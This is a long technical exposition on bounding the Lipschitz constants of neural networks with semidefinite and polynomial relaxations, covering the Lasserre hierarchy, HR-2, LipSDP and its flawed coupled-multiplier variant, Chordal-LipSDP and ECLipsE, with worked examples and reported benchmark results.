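The polynomial problem is NP-hard, so the next step is to relax it. Jean-Bernard Lasserre's 2001 method replaces the unknown point with an unknown probability distribution over the allowed points. This doesn't change the maximum, because the best distribution puts all its weight on the best point. The average of a polynomial is a linear function of the averages of its monomials. These averages, called *moments*, become the new unknowns.

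Not every list of numbers consists of the moments of some distribution, and describing exactly which lists do would be as hard as the original problem. The relaxation of order d therefore imposes only two kinds of necessary condition:

- The average of q² is nonnegative for every polynomial q of degree at most d. This is the same as saying that the *moment matrix* has no negative eigenvalue. Its rows and columns correspond to the monomials of degree at most d, and each entry is the moment of the product of its row and column monomials.
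- For every constraint g ≥ 0, the average of g·q² is nonnegative for every q for which g·q² has degree at most 2d. This gives one further matrix condition per constraint. For an equation g = 0, the matrix has to be zero.

For two variables x and s, the moment matrix of order one is

```
⎡   1      avg(x)    avg(s)  ⎤
⎢ avg(x)   avg(x²)   avg(xs) ⎥
⎣ avg(s)   avg(xs)   avg(s²) ⎦
```

Every allowed point satisfies all these conditions, so the maximum of the semidefinite program is always an upper bound on the true maximum. When the variables are bounded, the bounds converge to the true maximum as the order d grows. Magron and Wang add that for generic problems the bound equals the true maximum at some finite order. A user can confirm this when the moment matrix in the solution has the same rank as a suitable lower-order block of itself.

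Each program also has a dual, which looks for an identity

λ − p = σ_0 + Σ_i σ_i g_i,

where p is the polynomial to maximize, the g_i ≥ 0 are the constraints and every σ is a sum of squares of polynomials. Such an identity proves that λ is an upper bound, in the same way as LiPopt's identity does with products of constraints.

The moment matrix for n variables has C(n + d, d) rows at order d, which is n + 1 at order one and (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 at order two. A network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons has 240 variables: 80 inputs, 80 entries of t and 80 slopes. Its matrix has 241 rows at order one and 29,161 at order two. The order-two program also has about 144 million moments. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the matrix has 2,069 rows at order one and 2.1 million at order two. Storing the larger matrix in double precision would take about 37 terabytes.

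### What the second order adds

The order-one program is known as the *Shor relaxation* when all polynomials are at most quadratic, as they are for one hidden layer. It uses each slope constraint only on average. In the two-neuron example, the constraint on the first neuron is

avg((s_1 − ½)(x − 1)) ≥ 0,

and the expression inside is half the sum of s_1(x − 1) and (1 − s_1)(1 − x). The first term is negative if the neuron is on when it should be off. The second is positive if the neuron is correctly off, and it grows as x moves further below 1. The Shor relaxation only needs the sum to be nonnegative on average, so a rare, very negative x can make up for many cases in which the neuron is wrongly on. A larger input region leaves more room for this.

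At order two, multiplying the constraint by s_1² and by (1 − s_1)² separates the two terms, and each must be nonnegative on average. The second order can also multiply a constraint by squares that contain both slopes. For slopes equal to 0 or 1, the identity

1 − s_1 − s_2 = (s_1 + s_2 − 1)² · [(s_1 − ½)(x − 1) + (s_2 − ½)(−x − 1)]

holds, as one can check for the four patterns. Both products in the square brackets are nonnegative by the constraints, so s_1 + s_2 is at most 1. The full order-two relaxation therefore gives the exact Lipschitz constant.

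### Second order for pairs of variables only

The full second order is too large for realistic networks. The usual way to exploit sparsity, as in LiPopt, is to divide the variables into overlapping groups and use a separate matrix for each group. This doesn't help enough in a dense layer, because the input to every neuron depends on every x_i. According to slides by Chen and colleagues, the standard grouping for p inputs and p hidden neurons has one group with all inputs and all slopes. Its order-two matrix has (p + 1)(2p + 1) rows, or 13,041 for p = 80.

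Their compromise, called HR-2, applies the second order only to pairs of variables. For a network with one hidden layer, it has three parts:

1. It treats the values z entering the neurons as separate variables and forms the pairs {x_i, t_i} and {s_j, z_j}. Each pair gets its own order-two moment matrix, with 6 rows.
2. It imposes the equations z = W_1x + b_1, which involve all inputs at once, only through two averages. Both z − W_1x − b_1 and its square must have average zero.
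3. It adds one order-one moment matrix for all variables together. This matrix connects the pairs and contains the products t_i s_j that appear in the polynomial to maximize.

For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the large matrix has 2,569 rows, and there are 1,284 small matrices. The bound is at least as tight as the Shor relaxation's but no tighter than the full second-order relaxation's.

This grouping loses the convergence guarantee. For a sparse hierarchy to converge, each term of the polynomial and each constraint must fit into one group, and the groups must satisfy the same ordering condition as in LiPopt. Here the products t_i s_j and the equations for z span more than one group. Raising the order makes the moments within each pair more realistic, but the relation between different pairs stays at order one.

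In the two-neuron example, if x lies between −R and R with R > 1, solving the small programs by hand gives 1 + R/√(1 + R²) for the Shor relaxation and 2R²/(1 + R²) for HR-2.

| Method | Inputs within 2 of the origin | Inputs within 10 of the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes free in [0, 1] | 2 | 2 |
| Shor relaxation | 1.894 | 1.995 |
| HR-2 | 1.600 | 1.980 |
| Full second order | 1 | 1 |
| Exact constant | 1 | 1 |

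HR-2 clearly improves on the Shor relaxation for the small region but barely improves on it for the large one. Raising the order for the pairs would not lower the HR-2 values further, because the moments within each pair already come from an actual distribution.

The method in the NeurIPS paper by Chen and colleagues had no approximation guarantee, and the area chair asked whether one was possible. A later theorem by Wang and colleagues gives a partial answer for networks with one hidden layer. The Shor relaxation includes all the constraints of their semidefinite program, so its bound is also within a factor of 1.783 of the maximum over all on/off patterns, and HR-2 is at least as tight. This result does not bound the gap between that maximum and the true Lipschitz constant.

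### Results on random networks

Chen and colleagues ran their method on the same random networks as LiPopt. The table compares their bounds with LiPopt's at degree 3 and gives solver times in brackets. They used HR-2 for the networks with one hidden layer and an order-one version, HR-1, for those with two. As before, a higher sparsity value means more connections.

| Network | Sparsity value | Sampled lower bound | HR-2 or HR-1 | LiPopt, degree 3 |
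|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs, 80 hidden neurons | 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) |
| | 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 (7.8 s) | 2.86 (10 s) |
| | 60 | 1.65 | 2.41 (8.6 s) | 3.85 (21 s) |
| | 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71 s) |
| 40 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (3.8 s) |
| | 40 | 0.48 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (4.8 s) |
| | 60 | 0.61 | 1.82 (175 s) | 3.01 (7.9 s) |
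| | 80 | 0.62 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6.3 s) |

For networks with one hidden layer, the HR-2 bound stays between 31% and 46% above the sampled value as connections are added, while the LiPopt bound goes from 48% to 152% above it. The order-one matrix includes all pairs of variables, so it can account for sign conflicts that LiPopt's degree-2 and degree-3 products largely leave out. LiPopt at degree 4 was slightly tighter than HR-2 on the sparsest of these networks, but didn't work on the others.

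Most of the advantage over LiPopt comes from the order-one matrix. In averages over ten random networks per setting, Chen and colleagues also found that the Shor relaxation gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2 in less time. For inputs within 0.1 of a fixed point, HR-2 gave strictly tighter bounds on the networks with more connections and took about five times as long. The two-neuron example shows the same pattern.

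### Results on an MNIST network

The largest test used a dense MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had trained it to be robust, so its Lipschitz constants are small. The bounds are for one class score.

| Input region | Sampled lower bound | HR-2 | Shor relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 of the origin | 9.69 | 14.56 (3.4 hours) | 17.85 (48 minutes) |
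| Local region | 8.20 | 12.70 (5.7 hours) | 16.07 (70 minutes) |

The second-order terms lowered the bound by 18% for the large region and 21% for the local one. They closed at least 40% of the gap between the Shor relaxation and the true constant, since the true constant cannot be below the sampled value. The computation took four to five times as long. The gain is useful, but it was measured on a single, robustly trained network, and an ordinarily trained one might behave differently.

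Solver tolerance matters here too, and Magron and Wang cite cases where numerical inaccuracy led to wrong results in polynomial optimization. The repair described for LiPopt also works here, with two changes. One must first adjust the matrices that represent the sums of squares so that they have no negative eigenvalues. One must then multiply each remaining difference between coefficients by the largest value its monomial can take, because z and x can be much larger than 1.

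### Certifying predictions with one bound

A local bound normally applies to one input, so certifying many inputs would require solving many programs. Chen and colleagues avoided this by computing one bound for a box large enough to contain all the inputs and their perturbations. A prediction is then safe if the gap between scores is larger than the perturbation size times the bound.

They trained a network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. They then drew a million random points from a box and counted how many each method could certify. For perturbations of up to 0.01 per coordinate, HR-2 certified 87.5% and LiPopt at degree 3 certified 69.0%. At 0.03, the figures were 62.5% and 4.8%. At 0.05, HR-2 certified 37.2% and LiPopt none, so a moderate difference between two bounds can determine whether any points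 can be certified.

For the MNIST network, they bounded the score difference for each pair of digits. The problem is symmetric, so this took 45 programs instead of 90. The bounds ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. They certified 98.8% of the 10,000 test images for perturbations of up to 0.01, 90.2% for 0.05 and 67.6% for 0.1. An earlier certificate by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had reached 65% at 0.1. If each program took as long as one of the HR-2 runs in the table above, all 45 would take 6 to 11 days. After that, checking another image would only require evaluating the network.

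### The cost of additional layers

With two hidden layers, the polynomial contains products t_i s_j r_k, where s_j is a slope in the first layer and r_k a slope in the second. An order-one moment matrix contains only products of two variables, so the relaxation needs extra unknowns for these cubic terms. Chen and colleagues consider three ways to add them:

- Introduce a new variable for each product s_j r_k. Two layers of 100 neurons would add 10,000 variables to the large matrix, which they considered too many for any semidefinite solver.
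- Add a small matrix with rows for 1, t_i and s_j r_k for every cubic term. There is one such matrix for each path from an input to the last hidden layer.
- Add one larger matrix for each neuron in the second layer, with rows for 1, all the t_i and all the products s_j r_k.

For the network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10, the second option uses 16,000 matrices with 3 rows each, and the third uses 10 matrices with 81 rows each. For a dense MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100, the second option would need 23.5 million matrices. The third would need only 100 matrices with 1,085 rows each, but these would contain about 32.5 million new unknowns.

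The measured times reflect this growth. HR-1 needed between 166 and 271 seconds for 50 hidden neurons in two layers, while HR-2 needed less than 10 seconds for 80 in one layer. The two-layer bounds were also further from the sampled values, at 2.4 to 3.3 times their size. On the two sparsest of these networks, LiPopt at degree 4 gave tighter bounds. HR-2 gave tighter local bounds than HR-1 on the denser two-layer networks but took about three times as long.

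A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper suspected that the relaxation would perform poorly on deeper networks because it drops more constraints with each layer. The experiments stop at two hidden layers, so they don't settle this. However, each further layer raises the degree of the polynomial by one and requires another set of extra moments.

Even with one hidden layer, the large matrix remains an obstacle. It has two rows per input and two per hidden neuron, about twice as many as LipSDP's matrix for the same network. In their slides, Chen and colleagues say that HR-2 does not scale mainly because it depends on a semidefinite solver. The largest network they report is the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, where each bound took hours to compute.

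## Splitting one large constraint into smaller ones: sub-networks and chordal sparsity

LipSDP takes a lot of computation because a single semidefinite constraint covers the whole network. In their 2019 paper, Fazlyab and colleagues avoided this by cutting the network into pieces, bounding each piece separately and multiplying the bounds. This let them bound a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, but every cut can make the bound looser. Chordal-LipSDP, published in 2022, splits the constraint instead of the network. The zeros in LipSDP's matrix make this decomposition exact, so Chordal-LipSDP gives the same bound as LipSDP. It is faster than LipSDP mainly for networks with more than 20 layers, and the largest network in its experiments had 2,450 hidden neurons.

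### Fewer multipliers

The 2019 paper presents LipSDP as three programs with different numbers of multipliers. The table lists the number of multipliers in each program for a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Program | Multipliers | Count | Valid bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Network | one per neuron and one per pair of neurons | 125,250 | no |
| LipSDP-Neuron | one per neuron | 500 | yes |
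| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer | 5 | yes |

LipSDP-Layer works poorly when the neurons in a layer have very different incoming weights, as in the toy network, where it gives 3.42 instead of 2.83.

LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the tightest of the three, but it was later found to be wrong. Fazlyab and colleagues had already considered it impractical for networks of even modest size. When they coupled more and more random pairs of neurons in a network with 100 hidden neurons, the computation time grew quadratically with the number of coupled neurons.

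### Cutting the network into pieces

The product bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of single layers, and the same rule holds for groups of consecutive layers. One can run LipSDP on layers 1 to 5, then on layers 6 to 10 and so on, and multiply the resulting bounds. The groups share no unknowns, so several processors can solve them in parallel.

By the standard estimate, LipSDP needs on the order of n⁴m⁴ operations for n layers of m neurons. Splitting the network into pieces of s layers gives n/s programs of order s⁴m⁴ each, or n·s³·m⁴ operations in total. For fixed s, this total grows linearly with depth. For 500 layers split into pieces of five, the estimate falls by a factor of a million.

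Fazlyab and colleagues measured this on networks with 100 neurons per layer, which they split into five-layer pieces. They used a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 20 s | 3 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 32 s | 7 s |
| 50 | 5,000 | 87 s | 26 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 136 s | 40 s |
| 200 | 20,000 | 221 s | 65 s |
| 500 | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

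Cutting doesn't help with wide layers, since each piece contains at least one whole layer.

The cuts themselves loosen the bound. Cutting the toy network at its hidden layer leaves the map W_1x, with constant 2, and the map W_2 ReLU(z), with constant √5. Both constants are exact, but multiplying them only recovers the product bound of 4.47, well above the true constant of 2.83.

The bound from the pieces can never be lower than the bound from the full program. Suppose the cut is at layer k. The first piece ends with the values entering the activations of layer k and has bound L_1. The second piece starts with the outputs of layer k and has bound L_2. The activation between them has constant 1. Then

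L_1²L_2²‖Δ_0‖² − ‖W_{l+1}Δ_l‖² = L_2²(L_1²‖Δ_0‖² − ‖W_kΔ_{k−1}‖²) + L_2²(‖W_kΔ_{k−1}‖² − ‖Δ_k‖²) + (L_2²‖Δ_k‖² − ‖W_{l+1}Δ_l‖²).

LipSDP bounds the first and last brackets from below by weighted sums of slope inequalities. The middle bracket is at least 2Δ_kᵀ(W_kΔ_{k−1} − Δ_k), which is the slope inequality for layer k with all multipliers equal. Together, these multipliers form a feasible point of the full program that gives the bound L_1L_2. Solving the full program can give better multipliers for layer k, and it optimizes the multipliers on both sides of the cut jointly.

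Small losses at each cut can compound into a large one. Dividing 500 layers into pieces of five takes 99 cuts. If each cut made the bound 10% too high, the final bound would be about 12,500 times too high. Longer pieces reduce the number of cuts, but the computation required grows with the cube of their length.

### Why the multipliers cannot couple neurons

LipSDP-Network uses the fact that all neurons apply the same activation φ. Two neurons with inputs z_1 and z_2 give two points on the same graph, so the line between these points has a slope between 0 and 1:

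(φ(z_1) − φ(z_2)) · ((z_1 − z_2) − (φ(z_1) − φ(z_2))) ≥ 0.

This is correct for two neurons under the same network input. A Lipschitz bound, however, compares two network inputs and needs inequalities about changes. Let a_i be the change in what enters neuron i and b_i the change in what leaves it. Fazlyab and colleagues claimed that

(b_1 − b_2) · ((a_1 − a_2) − (b_1 − b_2)) ≥ 0.

In their proof, b_i = φ(z_i + a_i) − φ(z_i), a shifted copy of the activation evaluated at a_i. Each shifted copy is slope-restricted, but the shift depends on z_i, so two neurons with different z_i have different shifted copies. The points (a_1, b_1) and (a_2, b_2) then lie on different graphs, and slope restriction does not limit the slope of the line between them.

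Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of neuron 1 rises from −1.5 to 0, and the input of neuron 2 rises from 0 to 1. Neuron 1 stays off, so a = (1.5, 1) and b = (0, 1). The left side of the claimed inequality is (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper's quadratic form is twice this expression, so it equals −3. The printed value is −2, but the sign is what matters.)

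For ReLU, this form allows no coupling between neurons. LipSDP requires bᵀT(a − b) ≥ 0, where T is the symmetric matrix of multipliers. Suppose neuron 1 stays on, neuron 2 stays off and nothing else changes. Then b = (a_1, 0) and a − b = (0, a_2), so the expression equals T_12·a_1·a_2. Since a_1 and a_2 can have either sign, T_12 must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair of neurons, so T must be diagonal.

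Pauli and colleagues also showed how badly the final bound can fail. Their network has one input, two tanh neurons and one output:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The network approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons have the input weight −1, so every change of x changes their inputs equally and a_1 = a_2. The claimed inequality becomes −(b_1 − b_2)² ≥ 0, which forces b_1 = b_2. The output changes by b_2 − b_1, so the network would have to be constant. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive number as a Lipschitz bound. LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 1 for the same network, which is valid and only slightly too high.

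The original experiments could not have revealed the problem. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network almost matched a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This norm is the network's slope when every activation has slope 1, which may never happen, so it isn't a true lower bound. For the tanh network, the norm is 0, the same as the incorrect LipSDP-Network bound.

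LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer use only diagonal multipliers, so the error does not affect them. Pauli and colleagues restate the LipSDP theorem for diagonal matrices only.

### Coupled constraints of a different form

Valid inequalities that couple neurons do exist, but they don't fit LipSDP's original form. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove that

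(a_1 − a_2)² + 2b_1b_2 ≥ 0.

If a_1 and a_2 have the same sign, so do b_1 and b_2, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, b_1b_2 is at least a_1a_2 because activations never enlarge a change, so the left side is at least a_1² + a_2². For the ReLU changes that disproved the earlier claim, the expression equals 0.25.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues first guessed that the diagonal constraints captured everything quadratic inequalities can express about changes in a ReLU layer. They then found a small network for which the complete set of valid constraints gives a tighter Lipschitz bound. Describing the complete set for n neurons takes 4ⁿ conditions, one for each combination of on/off patterns at the two inputs, so ten neurons need more than a million. Each condition requires a matrix to be copositive, meaning its quadratic form is nonnegative for all vectors with nonnegative entries,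 and this is hard to check in general. A program for a large network could use only some of these constraints, such as the pairwise inequality above. The researchers describe their examples as academic.

### Sparse matrices as graphs

Chordal-LipSDP keeps the diagonal multipliers and uses the zeros in the matrix. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) first describes the zeros with a graph. Each row of the matrix is a vertex, and an edge joins vertices i and j if the entry in row i and column j may be nonzero.

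A *clique* is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. It is *maximal* if no larger clique contains it. A graph is *chordal* if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours in the cycle. For example, a triangle and a chain are chordal, but a square without diagonals is not.

The decomposition relies on a known theorem about sparse matrices. Let X be a symmetric matrix whose graph is chordal, with maximal cliques C_1, …, C_p. Then X has no negative eigenvalue exactly when

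X = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_p,

where each X_k has no negative eigenvalue and is zero outside the rows and columns of C_k. The sum always has no negative eigenvalue if none of its terms does. The useful part is the converse, which guarantees that such a decomposition exists.

A chain of three vertices gives the smallest interesting example:

```
⎡ 1  1  0 ⎤     ⎡ 1  1  0 ⎤     ⎡ 0  0  0 ⎤
⎢ 1  2  1 ⎥  =  ⎢ 1  1  0 ⎥  +  ⎢ 0  1  1 ⎥
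⎣ 0  1  1 ⎦     ⎣ 0  0  0 ⎦     ⎣ 0  1  1 ⎦
```

The cliques are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The middle entry belongs to both, so the decomposition must divide it between them. Only the division 1 + 1 works here. With 0.5 + 1.5, the first block would have a determinant of −0.5 and therefore a negative eigenvalue. For longer chains, the Schur complement gives the share of each shared entry that must go to the earlier clique, and the remainder goes to the next one.

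A square shows why the graph must be chordal. Suppose a matrix has 1.5 in every diagonal position, 1 for three of the square's edges, −1 for the fourth edge and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.09, so none of its eigenvalues are negative. The maximal cliques are the four edges, so a decomposition would have one two-by-two block per edge, with 1 or −1 off the diagonal. To have no negative eigenvalue, each block needs diagonal entries that add up to at least 2, which makes at least 8 for the four blocks. The matrix's diagonal entries add up to only 6, so no decomposition exists.

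### Adjacent layers as cliques

In LipSDP's matrix, only neighbouring layers share a block. Xue and colleagues leave out the rows for the outputs by using the product W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} in the block of the last hidden layer. They also flip the matrix's sign, so it must have no positive eigenvalue, but this doesn't affect the decomposition.

For ReLU, two neurons in the same hidden layer usually have a zero entry between them, because the corresponding block 2Λ_k is diagonal. A graph with edges only for the nonzero entries would not be chordal, because two neurons in one layer and two in the next would form a square without diagonals. Adding edges between all neurons in the same layer makes the graph chordal, and the theorem still applies because it allows entries on an edge to be zero. Each pair of adjacent layers is then a maximal clique, and the cliques form a chain.

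Chordal-LipSDP, as Xue and colleagues write it out, is the program

minimize γ subject to Z = Z_1 + … + Z_p and Z_k ⪯ 0 for every k,

where Z is the LipSDP matrix for the multipliers and γ, each Z_k is zero outside its clique, and Z_k ⪯ 0 means that Z_k has no positive eigenvalue. The blocks Z_k are additional unknowns. By the decomposition theorem, the same multipliers and γ are feasible in both programs, so the optimal bounds are identical.

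The largest network in the experiments has 2 inputs, 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons and a linear output layer, for a depth of 50. The LipSDP matrix has 2 + 49 · 50 = 2,452 rows. The clique containing the inputs and the first hidden layer has 52 rows, and the other 48 cliques have 100 rows each.

| | LipSDP | Chordal-LipSDP |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite constraints | 1 with 2,452 rows | 49 with at most 100 rows |
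| Entries in these matrices | 6.0 million | 0.48 million |
| Unknowns | 2,451 | 246,229 |
| Equations linking the blocks | none | 182,578 |

Factoring a dense matrix takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of its size. By that measure, factoring the 49 small matrices takes about 300 times fewer operations than factoring the large one. However, the split problem has a hundred times as many unknowns, and it needs a large set of equations to make the blocks add up to Z.

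The benefit of splitting depends on the network's depth. Adding a layer adds a block without enlarging the existing ones, while widening the layers enlarges every block. A network with one hidden layer has only one clique, which contains the whole matrix, so its constraint can't be split. For example, the MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons would keep its single constraint of 1,284 rows.

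Because of solver tolerance, the blocks may not add up exactly. They are only used to find the multipliers, so one can discard them and repair the bound as for LipSDP.

### Results on random networks

Xue and colleagues compared the two programs on 50 networks with random weights, 2 inputs and 2 outputs. The networks had 10 to 50 neurons per layer and depths of 5 to 50. They solved both programs with MOSEK, using a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, on a machine with 28 cores and 125 GB of memory.

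Chordal-LipSDP was much faster on deep networks, especially beyond depth 20, but not consistently faster at depth 10 or below. The authors say this is probably due to the overhead of creating many small constraints and the large equation that links them. At depth 10 and width 50, the cubic estimate gives about 11 times fewer operations for the small matrices than for the large one, so the overhead seems to cancel most of this advantage.

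The comparison also depended on how Xue and colleagues set up each program for the solver. Every semidefinite program has a dual with the same optimal value under mild conditions. Solving the dual was almost always much faster for LipSDP but made no noticeable difference for Chordal-LipSDP, so they solved Chordal-LipSDP in its original form. They also rescaled the weights to avoid numerical problems in the larger programs.

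Chordal-LipSDP needed more computing resources than LipSDP. On the network of depth 50 and width 50, the machine sometimes killed the process, presumably because it ran out of memory. This happened with a denser version of the program, which adds couplings between neurons, but not with the diagonal multipliers.

These experiments show that the decomposition saves time on deep, narrow networks, but not that it can handle much larger ones. The largest network had only 2 inputs and 2,450 hidden neurons, about as many neurons as the network on which LipSDP-Neuron exceeded Xu and Sivaranjani's 15-minute limit on a laptop. In 2019, cutting the network into pieces had already worked on networks with 20 times as many neurons, though with looser bounds. Later work also avoids the linking equations. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes ECLipsE as factoring the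 large constraint layer by layer.

### The uncertified gains from the band parameter

Chordal-LipSDP has a parameter τ that controls how dense the program is. At τ = 0, the multipliers are diagonal and the program is equivalent to LipSDP-Neuron. For larger τ, it also couples each neuron with up to τ neurons before and after it, counting through the layers in order. Most cliques grow by only τ rows, from 100 to 106 for τ = 6 in the largest network. At the maximum τ, the program becomes LipSDP-Network.

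Xue and colleagues found that raising τ lowered their estimates by at least a factor of ten while adding little to the running time, and they presented this as an efficient way to get tighter bounds. But raising τ adds the couplings that Pauli and colleagues had shown to be invalid. The two neurons in the tanh counterexample are adjacent, so τ = 1 is enough to produce a bound of 0 for a function with slope 0.93.

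The first version of the paper, from April 2022, does not mention the counterexample. In a footnote to the current version, Xue and colleagues acknowledge it and concede that in general only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. The lower estimates may still be above the true constants for some of the networks, but the program doesn't prove it. Xue and colleagues compared them only with other upper bounds, such as the product bound, so the comparison could not show whether an estimate was too low. The counterexample does not affect the speed comparison at τ = 0 or the proof that the two programs are equivalent.

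According to the footnote, the sparsity analysis remains valid, which could be useful for couplings that do hold. The pairwise inequality of Vahedi Noori and colleagues involves the changes entering a layer, which depend on the previous layer's outputs, and the changes leaving it. If both neurons are in the same layer, all the terms fit into the clique for that layer and the previous one. Chordal-LipSDP could therefore include such constraints without larger blocks, although each would add another multiplier. How much they would tighten the bound for a deep network is an open question.

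### The same sparsity in verification

Verification asks whether every input in a given region leads to an output in a safe set. Researchers had used a similar structure in semidefinite programs for this problem before Chordal-LipSDP. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, showed that the matrices in one such program have a block-arrow pattern and satisfy the conditions for chordal decomposition. Verification bounds the outputs themselves instead of their changes, so the biases do not cancel and the matrix needs a row for the constant 1. This row is coupled to every layer, which produces the arrow. Adding it to each clique keeps the graph chordal. Newton and Papachristodoulou reported a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy.

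Pairwise slope constraints are valid in verification because they compare two neurons under the same input, but they suit sparse methods poorly. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) leaves them out for two reasons. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of neurons, so a network with 2,450 hidden neurons has about 3 million pairs. A constraint between neurons in distant layers also puts a nonzero entry where the decomposition needs a zero.

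Exploiting sparsity can speed up verification at much lower depth. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) reports that it cut the time needed to verify an MNIST classifier with two layers of 64 neurons by two orders of magnitude. Chordal-LipSDP showed no clear gain even at depth 10. The number of unknowns likely explains the difference. In many verification relaxations, the matrix entries are themselves the unknowns, as in a moment matrix, and splitting the matrix removes most of the ones linking distant layers. LipSDP starts with only one unknown per neuron, and splitting its matrix adds many more.

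## One small semidefinite program per layer: ECLipsE

Chordal-LipSDP replaces LipSDP's large constraint with small ones, but it must still solve them together because equations link the blocks. ECLipsE solves the small problems one at a time, from the first layer to the last, and passes a single matrix from each layer to the next. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) first did this with one multiplier per layer in *Compositional Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, and their NeurIPS 2024 version uses one per neuron.

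On random networks, ECLipsE's bounds were at most about 1% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's wherever both were available. A network with 100 layers of 100 neurons took about three minutes on a laptop. Wide layers are still a problem, and ECLipsE ran for more than 30 minutes without finishing on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons.

### An exact recursion over the layers

ECLipsE builds on the recursion for checking a feasible point of LipSDP, in which each Schur complement removes one layer from the LMI:

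M_1 = I, M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

This part of the method doesn't loosen the bound, because the large matrix is positive definite exactly when every M_k is positive definite and γ exceeds σ_max(W_{l+1} M_{l+1}⁻¹ W_{l+1}ᵀ). Positive definite matrices come arbitrarily close to the boundary cases, which have a zero eigenvalue, so minimizing the final γ over all the multipliers jointly would give the LipSDP-Neuron bound.

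Xu and Sivaranjani double the multipliers and write the recursion as M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i, starting from M_0 = I. They also count the output layer, so a 100-layer network in their experiments has 99 hidden layers.

In their slides, Xu and Sivaranjani call M the "messenger matrix". It summarizes what the earlier layers can do. For any two inputs, the changes satisfy

Δ_kᵀ M_{k+1} Δ_k ≤ ‖Δ_0‖²,

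and the later layers need no other information about the first k.

### The program at each layer

Evaluating the recursion is easy once the multipliers are known. Finding the best multipliers is harder because Λ_1 affects every later matrix. ECLipsE avoids the joint problem by choosing the multipliers greedily. When it reaches layer k, M_k is fixed, and it chooses Λ_k by solving

maximize c subject to M_{k+1} ⪰ c · W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1}.

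M_{k+1} is quadratic in Λ_k, and a semidefinite program needs a linear constraint. Another Schur complement, this time adding a block instead of removing one, gives the equivalent form

```
⎡ 2Λ_k − c·W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1}    Λ_k F_k^{1/2} ⎤
⎣       F_k^{1/2} Λ_k                I       ⎦  ⪰ 0
```

where F_k = W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ is a known matrix. For a layer of m neurons, this program has 2m rows and m + 1 unknowns. For 100 layers of 100 neurons with 4 inputs and one output, LipSDP's matrix has 9,905 rows, while ECLipSE solves 99 programs with 200 rows each.

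At the optimum, 1/c equals σ_max(W_{k+1} M_{k+1}⁻¹ W_{k+1}ᵀ). This is the γ the recursion would give if the network ended with W_{k+1}. Each program therefore finds the smallest squared Lipschitz bound for the network through W_{k+1}, with all earlier multipliers held fixed. At the last hidden layer, W_{l+1} is the output matrix, and 1/√c is the bound for the whole network.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that every program has a feasible point, so the procedure can always continue to the next layer. In the notation used here, Λ_k = I/σ is feasible, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of F_k. This gives M_{k+1} ⪰ I/σ, so the optimal 1/c is at most σ · σ_max(W_{k+1})². Each layer thus multiplies the squared bound by at most the square of its largest singular value, so the ECLipsE bound is never worse than the product bound.

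The repair for solver tolerance described for LipSDP takes little extra work here, because ECLipsE already computes every M_k from the recursion.

The method needs only the weight matrices. Its Python package, *eclipse-nn* on PyPI, requires an activation with slopes in [0, 1]. Leaky ReLU meets this condition, but the bound does not use the fact that its slope for negative inputs is a small positive number rather than zero.

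### The ellipsoid picture

The greedy choice has a geometric interpretation. The vectors v with vᵀ M_{k+1} v ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. By the inequality above, this ellipsoid contains every change in the output of layer k that an input change of length at most 1 can cause. Different multipliers give different ellipsoids, all of which contain these changes.

The next weight matrix maps the ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, whose longest semi-axis has length 1/√c. Maximizing c over Λ_k makes that semi-axis as short as possible. Equivalently, it makes the region ‖W_{k+1} v‖² ≤ 1/c as small as possible while still containing the original ellipsoid.

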